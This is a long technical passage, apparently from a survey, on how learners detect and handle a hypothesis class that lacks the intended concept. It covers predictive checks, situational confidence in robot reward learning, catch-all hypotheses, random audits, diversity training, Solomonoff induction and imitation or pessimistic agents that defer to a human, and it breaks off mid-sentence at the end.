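A single mistaken label can also empty the version space. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes a learner that asks a person to compare pairs of behaviours and uses the answers to narrow down a set of possible reward functions. The learner allows for false answers, which may come from carelessness, a deliberate attack or two behaviours that look very similar. But the paper assumes that the person's true reward function is in the set, so if no function in the set fits all the answers, some of the answers must be false. It doesn't consider the possibility that the set lacks the right reward function.

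### Predictive checks

A predictive check compares the data with what the fitted model would have generated. In the earlier example with 200 labelled pictures, the learner became almost certain of the contrast rule. The rule allowed for a 10 percent error rate, so about 20 labels should have contradicted it, usually between 12 and 28, but 50 did. If the rule and its error rate were right, the probability of 50 or more would be about one in a billion.

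The check has to use a summary of the data, such as the number of contradictions, rather than the probability of the exact data, because any particular sequence of 200 coin flips is extremely improbable even if the coin is fair. A comment on Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) makes this point in arguing that rejecting a hypothesis whenever it gives the data a low probability would make rejection too easy.

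A check can also miss a fault that does not affect the chosen summary. If the learner can adjust the error rate, it will set it to 25 percent, which predicts exactly 50 contradictions. A further test is to show the person the same 50 pictures again. If the labels were random slips, the person would repeat only 12 or 13 of them. If the person repeats all 50, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the learner lacks the rule the person is using, or the person is making a consistent mistake.

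### Situational confidence

A robot that learns from a person's movements must also judge whether a poor fit comes from human error or a missing hypothesis. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person did, and calls this estimate situational confidence.

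The method assumes that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they tend to choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones. A path x has features Φ(x), such as its total distance from a table, and a hypothesis θ gives each feature a weight. The cost of the path is θ·Φ(x), and the probability that the person chooses it is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all the paths x′ that the person could have chosen. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes more certain to choose the cheapest path. (In the obedience experiments of Milli and colleagues, β had the opposite meaning.) Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1, since doubling θ and halving β would leave every probability the same.

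Designers usually set β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and update a joint belief over θ and β after each demonstration:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old b(θ, β).

For example, the earlier coffee robot's only feature was the length of each route. The person chose a 7-metre route over routes of 5 and 9 metres to avoid a laptop. With one feature, θ is either +1, a preference for short routes, or −1, a preference for long ones.

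| β | Probability of the 5-metre route if the person prefers short routes | Probability of the 7-metre route under either preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A choice of 5 metres would be evidence for a high β and a preference for short routes. The choice of 7 metres is evidence for β = 0 under both preferences. If the person chooses 7 metres ten times, the odds of β = 0 over β = 1 increase by a factor of more than 30,000.

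The robot flags the input if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. It can then stop and ask the person what they meant, or ignore the input and carry on. If it instead plans with its updated belief, the effect is similar to ignoring the input, because at β = 0 every θ gives the demonstration the same probability, so the robot's belief about θ doesn't change.

### Demonstrations with a robot arm

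Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, it used 19 combinations of weights, nine values of β, and 1,500 sample paths instead of all possible paths.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. The other two passed too close to the laptop. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot spread its belief roughly evenly over all the objectives, at low values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence further.

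The method was less reliable when a known feature happened to match the missing one. When people were in a different position, some paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. One such path could make the robot highly confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Its confidence was lower after all 12 demonstrations, because other people's paths had avoided their bodies but not the laptop.

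The robot could also be unsure even when it had the right feature. That feature penalized the distance to the table summed along the whole path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration did not clearly identify the objective, though all 12 together did.

### Learning less from unexplained corrections

A robot that is already moving has little time to update a belief over every θ and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficiently the person pushes the arm. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows, then finds the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If u is the actual push and u* the weakest one, the estimate is

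β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people want to save effort. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes it straight down, which is efficient. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower the arm slightly by accident, but a much weaker push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is small. If the weakest push has a strength of 1, an actual push of 1.1 gives a β̂ more than 100 times as high as a push of 5.

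The robot then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ − α · w · (Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)),

where α sets the size of the step and w is the estimated probability that some θ explains the push. Ordinary methods set w to 1, so the robot learns from every push as if it understood it. With a small β̂, w is usually small too, and the weights hardly change. To calibrate w, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 other people whom they had told which feature to correct.

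In the user study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. In those tasks, the new method had significantly lower regret than the ordinary method (p = 0.001). Regret is the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the correct path. The new method's weights also changed less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the right feature, the two methods' regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991).

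Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). There was no significant difference in whether they thought the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). A robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning something false, but it still doesn't know that the cup should be upright. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had already reported the same user study in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), so the two papers provide only one test of the method.

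Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation may be that an expressive hypothesis class can explain almost any single input. If the coffee robot could represent a preference for routes of exactly 7 metres, that hypothesis would explain the person's choice perfectly and the robot would detect no problem, but the hypothesis would be wrong as soon as someone moved the laptop. It takes many varied inputs to show that no single hypothesis explains them all. A low β also doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose.

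### "Something else" as a hypothesis

Another approach is to add a hypothesis that is true if all the others are false. In a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics reproduces, the statistician L. J. Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". G. A. Barnard asked what probability "something else" gives to a penny coming up heads. Without an answer, Bayes' rule cannot update the weight of "something else". Dennis Lindley replied that posterior probabilities are always conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far. E. S. Pearson remarked that people start out knowing this but forget it by the time they reach the answer.

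The philosopher Abner Shimony called this extra hypothesis the catch-all. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, explains that it combines every hypothesis that nobody takes seriously or has thought of yet. Some of these would make the evidence certain and others would make it very unlikely, so the probability of the evidence under the catch-all depends on how much weight each one deserves. Salmon argues that estimating this probability would require guessing the future history of science.

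The probability that the catch-all gives the evidence can determine the result. Suppose the food inspector gives the catch-all a starting weight of 1 percent and divides the rest equally between a careful and a careless kitchen. After five positive tests, the catch-all's weight rises to 98 percent if it made those results certain, but falls to 0.06 percent if it gave them a probability of 0.00001.

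Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about the catch-all's starting weight. Savage thought it was usually very small. Salmon, drawing on Shimony, argued for a fairly high one, because scientists have often not yet thought of the right theory. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number. Salmon's solution is to compare two theories by the ratio of their posterior probabilities, in which the catch-all cancels out. As Salmon acknowledges, this ranks the theories without evaluating either individually.

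The philosopher John Earman stressed a related difficulty, the "problem of new theories". Standard Bayesian learners give zero weight to hypotheses outside their class, and no evidence can raise a weight of zero. A learner with a catch-all hypothesis could instead give a new theory some of the catch-all's weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a newly discovered disease becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms, leaving the catch-all to cover only the remaining causes. Earman objected that later theories would receive smaller and smaller weights, and that this does not describe scientific revolutions well.

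Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the weight of the catch-all undefined. If the inspector thinks of the hypothesis "the strips are contaminated" and adds it with the same starting weight as her two original hypotheses, the five old results give it 99.97 percent of the weight that the three share. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that scientists typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence is very improbable under all the current ones, but their model does not include the decision to start looking.

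A program can use a catch-all if a designer specifies the probabilities the catch-all gives to the data. In the method of Bobu and colleagues, β = 0 is the catch-all, since it treats every path as equally likely. For yes/no labels, the equivalent hypothesis is that each label is a coin flip, but a poor rule can easily fit better than that. With equal starting weights, the contrast rule with its 10 percent error rate is still about 2,200 times as likely as the coin-flip hypothesis after the 200 picture labels, even though the predictive check clearly rejects the contrast rule.

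### Recent tests and detection methods

Researchers can test whether an AI model can detect a missing answer by removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaced the correct answers with "none of the above", and the accuracy of language models fell from about 63 percent to 28.5 percent. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. The models remained almost as confident after the correct answer was removed, and gave "none of the above" very little probability.

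In newer results, how often models reject every listed answer depends heavily on what the wrong answers are. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models picked "none of the above" for 93 to 100 percent of lists made up of random wrong answers. They did so for 79 to 88 percent of lists that used the original wrong answers from HotpotQA, a question-answering collection, and for only 7 to 37 percent of lists from ECtHR, a collection of European human rights cases. The candidates in a version space are more like plausible wrong answers than random ones, because each of them fits all the data so far.

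Some methods look for a narrower fault, in which the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations did not teach it properly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* detects this from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who pays attention to the laptop will keep the cup at a similar distance from it each time. If the distance varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The method compares the variation with simulated cases in which the demonstrator did or did not optimize the feature. The robot then names the doubtful features and asks for demonstrations that take them into account. The method cannot detect a missing feature, because a robot that does not measure the distance to a person's body cannot tell how much that distance varies.

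*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare. Across 20 simulated setups, the reward after five questions was on average 13 percent higher than with a standard method. But if the robot wrongly decides that a feature was poorly taught, it discards what it had correctly learned about that feature from the demonstrations. The user study, with 12 participants, did not test this risk because the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis.

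### What no test of the data can reveal

Suppose the intended concept c is missing from the class, but some candidate h gives the same label as c on every input the person has labelled. Then no test of those labels can reveal that c is missing.

The proof compares a person who means c with a person who means h. They give identical labels, so a test that uses only the labels and the hypothesis class must give the same result for both or, if it is randomized, raise an alarm with the same probability for both. The test therefore raises a false alarm about the person who means h, whose concept is in the class, as often as it correctly warns about the person who means c. In the tank parable, someone who wanted to sort photographs by brightness would have given the same training labels.

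The same is true if the learner chooses its own questions. It asks both people the same first question, and as long as their answers match, it keeps asking them the same questions. It can tell the two people apart only once it asks about an input on which c and h disagree. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, studies a similar problem in which the rewards in two worlds differ only on a small subset of cases and the learner can ask only a limited number of questions.

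A learner can still warn that its data include no US tanks in sunshine, but that warning would be just as appropriate if brightness were the intended concept. To find out whether the intended concept is missing from its hypothesis set, the learner needs labels for other inputs or another kind of information, such as an explanation from the person. In the bar example, one label for the evening when all three patrons came would have been enough.

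### Random audits

A person can supply such labels by checking a random sample of cases, including those on which all the candidates agree. If the person confirms that all the candidates are wrong about even one case, the intended concept is missing from the hypothesis set.

If unanimous errors make up a share p of all cases, an audit of n cases misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one with 95 percent probability, the audit needs

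n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.1 percent, this is 2,995 cases. If the candidates agree on 80 percent of all cases, auditing only those reduces the number to about 2,400. An audit of 3,000 cases that finds no unanimous errors is good evidence that p is below 0.1 percent. But a system that handles a million cases a day could still make almost 1,000 of these errors daily.

The auditor's own mistakes add to the work. With p = 0.1 percent, 3,000 cases contain three unanimous errors on average. If the auditor mislabels 1 percent of cases, about 30 more will look like system errors, and someone has to recheck them all.

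An audit measures how common errors are only in the cases it samples from, and an optimizer can make a rare error common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* models language-model training as multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. Suppose a bad answer has an original probability of one in a million, its reward is 0.7 higher than that of every other answer, and λ is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the trained model gives it about 55 percent of the time. An audit of 3,000 answers from the original model would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. An audit of the trained model would find it almost immediately, so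 developers need to repeat audits after each round of optimization.

An audit before deployment also cannot include cases that arise only afterwards. If US tanks have never appeared in sunshine, p may be zero among the available cases, and a larger sample does not help. The person can keep auditing after deployment, but detection takes time. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, a person audits 100 of them at random, and a change in conditions makes the candidates unanimously wrong on 0.1 percent of all cases. The person needs 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of these errors, and by then the system has made about 300. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not where a single error would be serious.

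## Adding features and enlarging the hypothesis class

If an audit shows that all the candidates are wrong about some case, the obvious repair is to give the learner more hypotheses. In the bar example, one extra rule, "a fight needs both A and B", would have been enough. But a larger class usually also contains more wrong hypotheses that fit the labels so far, and the learner may need more questions to rule them out.

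### What each added family costs

Li and colleagues describe how a KWIK learner can combine several families of hypotheses. Their union algorithm runs a separate learner for each family. If any of these learners outputs ⊥, or if two of them give different answers, the union algorithm outputs ⊥ and receives the label. It then drops every family whose learner gave a wrong answer. If the k families need at most B₁, …, B_k questions on their own, the combined learner asks at most

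(k − 1) + B₁ + … + B_k

questions. The k − 1 covers disagreements between families, since each of those eliminates at least one family. (The paper states the bound with 1 − k, but its proof gives k − 1.) If every family contains a single hypothesis, the other terms are zero and the formula gives the |H| − 1 of the enumeration algorithm.

In one example, the target is a function of a single number x, and the learner considers all straight lines and all functions |x − c|, the distance from an unknown point c. The learner receives the labels 2 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 8. The only line that fits is x/3 + 4/3, and the only distance function that fits is |x − 4|. At x = 1 the line gives 5/3 and the distance function gives 3, so the learner asks for the label there, receives 3 and drops the lines. It has asked three questions, fewer than the maximum of five, because the first two labels narrowed both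 families to one function each. A learner with only lines would have stopped after two questions without discovering that its prediction of 5/3 at x = 1 was wrong.

Choosing between families can take many more questions when labels are noisy, because a single label can no longer eliminate a family. For two families, the proof by Li and colleagues allows up to 8 ln(3/δ)/ε² questions about inputs on which they disagree. With an accuracy margin ε of 0.1 and a failure rate δ of 5 percent, that is about 3,300 questions, in addition to those each family needs on its own.

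### When the class contains every rule

A designer could try to guarantee realizability by including every possible rule. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rule can label each input positive or negative, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules. If the intended concept depends only on these features, it must be one of these rules. The table compares this class with the instigator–peacemaker rules for the bar.

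| Patrons | Possible groups | Instigator–peacemaker rules | Question limit | All rules | Question limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 256 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 19 | about 4.3 billion | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 90 | 89 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1,024 |

With every rule included, the learner never makes a unanimous error, but it also never generalizes. Changing a surviving rule's answer on one unseen input, and nowhere else, gives another rule that fits the labels equally well, so exactly half of the surviving rules answer "yes" on that input. The learner therefore has to request the label of every input once and memorize it. In the three-patron bar, two rules remain after it has seen seven of the eight groups, and they disagree about the eighth. With photographs, which hardly ever repeat exactly, it would request a label for nearly every one.

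Weighting all the rules equally doesn't help, because the learner then gives every unseen input a 50 percent chance of "yes". To generalize, it has to give some rules more weight than others. Suppose it has seen every group except {A, B, C}, and the two remaining rules are "A and B fight whenever both are there" and "A and B fight unless C is there too". If the prior gives the first rule 99 times as much weight, the learner predicts a fight with 99 percent confidence. If the second rule is the correct one, that prediction is wrong, even though the learner's class contains the correct rule.

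Instead of guessing which rules to include, the designer now has to guess which ones deserve the most weight. Enough labels can correct a prior that gives the right rule very little weight, but not one that leaves the rule out. However, a learner that is already 99 percent confident may not request those labels.

*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) proves which classes allow a learner to limit its total number of mistakes. The learner predicts an endless sequence of yes/no labels and sees the true label after each prediction. The limit may depend on the true rule but not on the inputs. This is possible exactly when the class is the union of a finite or infinite list of families, each of which has a learner with a fixed maximum number of mistakes. The class of all rules on infinitely many inputs does not meet this condition, because for any learner it contains a rule that contradicts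 every prediction.

Lu's algorithm gives the nth family on the list a score of n plus the number of mistakes that family's learner would have made so far, and follows the family with the lowest score. If the true rule is in family k, whose learner makes at most d mistakes, the algorithm makes at most (d + k)² mistakes. With d = 2, this bound is 9 if the right family is first on the list and 10,404 if it is hundredth. The order of the list therefore acts as a preference for hypotheses in earlier families. Since k is unknown, there is no way to tell during learning how many mistakes are still to come.

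### Teaching a robot a missing feature

A learner can also start with a small hypothesis class and enlarge it only when it seems inadequate. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot estimates how well its features explain a person's correction. If this estimate, called situational confidence, falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

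The person does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person puts the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance is acceptable. A small neural network learns to compute the feature's value φ(s) for each state s of the robot and its surroundings. It uses the model

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)),

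and training makes this probability high whenever s comes before s′ in a trace. One trace provides many such pairs. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741. Training also pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. The robot then adds the feature to its reward function with a weight of zero, and uses the original correction to adjust the weight.

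In tests with a real robot arm, an expert taught six features, including keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person. With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely matched the true ones across 10,000 test states, many of them far from the traces. The robot learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalized passing between two objects.

The researchers then gave the robot three tasks, each with one missing feature, and compared feature teaching with a network that learned the reward from full demonstrations. Feature teaching gave a more accurate reward however much data the two methods had (p < 0.0001). The demonstrations averaged 61 states, so the advantage did not come from feature teaching having longer recordings.

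In a user study, 12 people taught three features to a simulated arm, with ten traces for each feature. Their features were far more accurate than those of an untrained network. They did not differ significantly from the expert's features (p = 0.096), though Bobu and colleagues caution that this does not mean the two were equally good. All the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them which feature to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out what the robot is missing after it fails to understand a correction. People may also not know how to demonstrate some abstract features, such as comfort.

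The new feature can depend only on the robot's raw inputs. If these do not include the laptop's position, the robot can learn to avoid a fixed area, but it will avoid the wrong place once someone moves the laptop. Richer raw inputs can make training harder. Bobu and colleagues found that spurious correlations between inputs made it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together. They used only positions or only orientations for each feature, which still meant narrowing the hypothesis class by hand.

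A longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), keeps the confidence threshold and tests the method in two reward-learning settings. The 2026 methods in *Robots That Know What to Ask* and *Asking Smarter Questions* repair only features the robot already has. Someone still has to supply a missing feature, although a language model may be able to suggest it.

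### Training networks to disagree

A large neural network can often represent both the shortcut and the intended concept, but ordinary training tends to find only the simpler one. Two methods from 2022 train several classifiers to fit the same labels while giving different answers on unlabelled data.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs, or "heads". Every head must fit the labelled pictures. On unlabelled pictures, training also reduces the mutual information between the heads, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about another's. If training rewarded only disagreement, a head could use the same feature as another and reverse the answers. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

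Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the labelled set, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird was in front of land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The unlabelled set also contained birds on mismatched backgrounds. They reported the lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background. DivDis, with two heads, reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for two networks trained separately. Using extra labels to choose between the separate networks raised the figure only to 36.0 percent, since neither had learned to ignore the background.

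DivDis is not always the best choice when the shortcut is imperfect. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, its accuracy on its worst group was 55.0 percent, while another method reached 81.1 percent. That method needed labels showing which group each validation picture belonged to, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6 percent.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BAT, a method that trains networks one after another. It trains the second network to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. The paper proves, for a simplified case, that if the first network uses colour and the unlabelled data contain new combinations of colour and shape, the second network will use shape.

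The D-BAT experiments also used training sets with a perfect shortcut. In one, each handwritten digit had its own colour. In the others, each picture joined a digit to a piece of clothing or a vehicle, and either half predicted the label. In the test sets, the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training, then accuracy for the better of two D-BAT networks.

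| Training pictures | Unlabelled data from the test distribution | Unlabelled data of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |

The choice of unlabelled data matters most in the last row. Most of the improvement disappeared when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

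Both methods assume that the learner's hypothesis class contains the intended concept. Lee and colleagues assume that at least one of the rules that fit the training data almost perfectly also works well on the new data. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some function in the class is optimal for both the training data and the new data. The tank learner that measures only brightness and contrast violates these assumptions. One of its two heads could learn the brightness rule and the other the contrast rule, and the person's label would again select the contrast rule.

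Even when the class contains the intended concept, training for diversity can lead the learner away from it. If most of the unlabelled pictures of Soviet tanks are sunny, a correct head's answers are correlated with those of a brightness head, so DivDis penalizes the desired pair. D-BAT can fail if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the original ones, for example because they come from another camera. The second network can then use brightness on the original pictures and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another feature.

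### Working with a class that is only nearly right

A learner can also leave its hypothesis class unchanged and tolerate hypotheses that contradict a few answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* collects a person's comparisons in batches, usually of ten. If the designers expect at most 20 percent of the answers to be false, the learner keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight answers in each batch of ten. The true reward function contradicts only the false answers, so the learner keeps it as long as no batch contains more than two false answers.

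In one experiment, a simulated person compared the movements of a simulated walking robot and gave false answers 30 percent of the time. The method scored 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for a robot that used the true reward. With no false answers, the method scored 459 and the standard method 444. The researchers had set the tolerance to the actual rate of false answers. In a separate test with 20 percent false answers, a tolerance of 30 percent did little harm, but a tolerance of zero greatly reduced performance.

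If the class lacks the true reward function, the same counting argument shows that a close approximation would survive if it never contradicted more than two answers in a batch. That condition is demanding, because a function that contradicts each answer with a probability of 20 percent exceeds the limit in about 32 percent of batches and has only about a 2 percent chance of surviving ten. The learner also selects comparisons on which its candidates disagree, and an approximation may be wrong more often on these than on average. A higher tolerance would make the approximation more likely to survive, but each batch would then eliminate fewer bad functions.

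Lang and Forré's broader models, which cover the exact model of a person's values and beliefs, also have a drawback. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity about the person's values as the exact model does.

One of their examples shows why a broader model can need more data. A child called Alice rates stories, and her ratings are weighted sums of four features: rule-breaking (r), non-linear storytelling (n), scariness (s) and moral lessons (m). The learner knows how strongly each feature is present in each story but not the weights. Alice's first three ratings give

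r + m = −3,  n + m = 1,  s + m = 0.

These equations leave the weights undetermined. A fourth story gives 3n + 2m = 4, and the learner can then work out that r = −2, n = 2, s = 1 and m = −1.

Now suppose the model leaves out scariness. The third equation becomes m = 0, so the first three ratings give r = −3 and n = 1. The model fits these ratings perfectly, so the learner has no uncertainty left but wrongly concludes that Alice doesn't mind moral lessons. The learner would have no reason to seek the fourth rating, which the model predicts will be 3. If the learner received that rating anyway, the 4 would show that something was missing. The four-feature model includes the true one, so a learner using it stays uncertain until it has the fourth rating.

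Prior knowledge can sometimes replace a rating. Without the third story, the other three ratings determine every weight except s. Lang and Forré show that the learner can recover s if it is given the constraint that a child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always opposite (s = −m). If that constraint were false, the learner would get s wrong but still fit the three ratings perfectly. Their results require the broader model to cover the true one exactly. Lang and Forré leave the approximate case to future work.

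## Universal priors: including every computable hypothesis

A designer who adds hypotheses one family at a time has to guess which ones the learner will need. A universal prior avoids this guess by giving some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964, and the resulting method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction. If the intended concept is computable, the hypothesis class contains it.

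### The mixture and its bound

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the task as predicting a sequence of bits one at a time. For the tank classifier, each bit could be a label, with 1 for "Soviet" and 0 for "US". A hypothesis μ gives a probability μ(x) to every finite sequence x. Solomonoff's mixture is a weighted sum of all the computable hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x),

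where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2.

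The probability of a sequence x is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The negative natural log of the probability that the mixture assigns to x is therefore the mixture's total log loss, and −ln μ(x) is the total log loss of μ. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2 nats. For a concept whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, that is about 693 nats, however long the sequence.

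If the concept determines every label exactly, its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 693 nats. Each time the mixture assigns the correct label a probability of 50 percent or less, it loses at least 0.693 nats, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Assigning the correct label a probability of 0.1 percent adds 6.9 nats of loss and can happen at most 100 times. But the bound does not limit when these errors occur, so one could come after a million correct predictions.

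Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways to read such results. Under realizability, when the data come from a computable source, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. But the bound on the loss holds for every sequence, including those that no program generates. Even if a person's concept were uncomputable, the mixture would predict almost as well as the best computable rule, though that rule might be poor. Lu shows that the agnostic guarantee is weaker for learners that must answer yes or no, because the number of extra mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of predictions.

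### Shortcuts and exceptions

A universal prior can still strongly favour the wrong rule. Suppose the brightness rule has a 200-bit program and the tank-type rule has a 1,000-bit program. The brightness rule then starts with 2⁸⁰⁰ times as much weight, and pictures that fit both rules do not change that ratio.

A picture of a US tank in sunshine rules out the plain brightness rule, but not the rule "use brightness, except for this picture". If each exception adds 20 bits, the patched brightness rule needs about 40 exceptions before the tank-type rule has as much weight. Until then, the mixture may keep mislabelling new US tanks in sunshine.

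Because of patched programs, requiring all remaining candidates to agree is also useless, as it is when the class contains all possible rules. For any unseen case, an extra instruction in the intended concept's program can reverse its answer on that case alone, so some candidate always disagrees with the intended concept.

The patched program has less weight than the original, about a billionth as much if the extra instruction takes 30 bits. Researchers have therefore designed learners that compare only the most probable hypotheses.

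### Copying a person's actions

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that learns to act as a particular person would. Its hypotheses are policies, which give the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
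2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose, and it updates its weights on the choice.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the policies have weights of 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent. The system keeps only the first two, because 9 is less than a tenth of 99, the sum of the first three weights. Suppose one of the two turns left with probability 70 percent and right with 30, while the other turns each way with probability 50 percent. The system uses the lower probability for each direction, so it turns left 50 percent of the time, turns right 30 percent of the time, and asks in the other 20 percent. If one policy always turned left and the other always turned right, the system would always ask.

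As long as the person's true policy is among the policies kept, the system never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. Wrong policies in the set can only make the system ask more often.

If w is the prior weight of the true policy, that policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this is 99 percent. The system may never stop asking entirely, but it asks less and less. If θ is its probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

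E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all steps. Cohen and colleagues also show that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. This requires the true policy to stay in the set, and the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The bound on asking is very loose. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows as the fourth power of 1/w, whereas the bound on the mixture's log loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. With two actions and the figures above, the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹. For a policy with a 1,000-bit program, the limit exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰.

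The system did far better than this in a simulation. It imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and its class contained about half a million policies, including the true one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so the system asked for help with roughly 4 percent of them.

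The theory assumes that the true policy is in the class. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a person will never match the real person exactly, and they leave approximate models to future research. They also have no general method for choosing α, which depends on the unknown w. Letting the person choose all the actions at first is a partial remedy, because the true policy gains weight before the system begins to act.

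### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent whose hypotheses are models of the world that predict its observations and rewards. The agent collects the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest.

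Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the next action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero.

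Their safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let μ_E be a copy that differs only in predicting zero reward forever once E occurs. Before E, the two models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E. If β is high enough for the agent to include μ_E, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause E is at most

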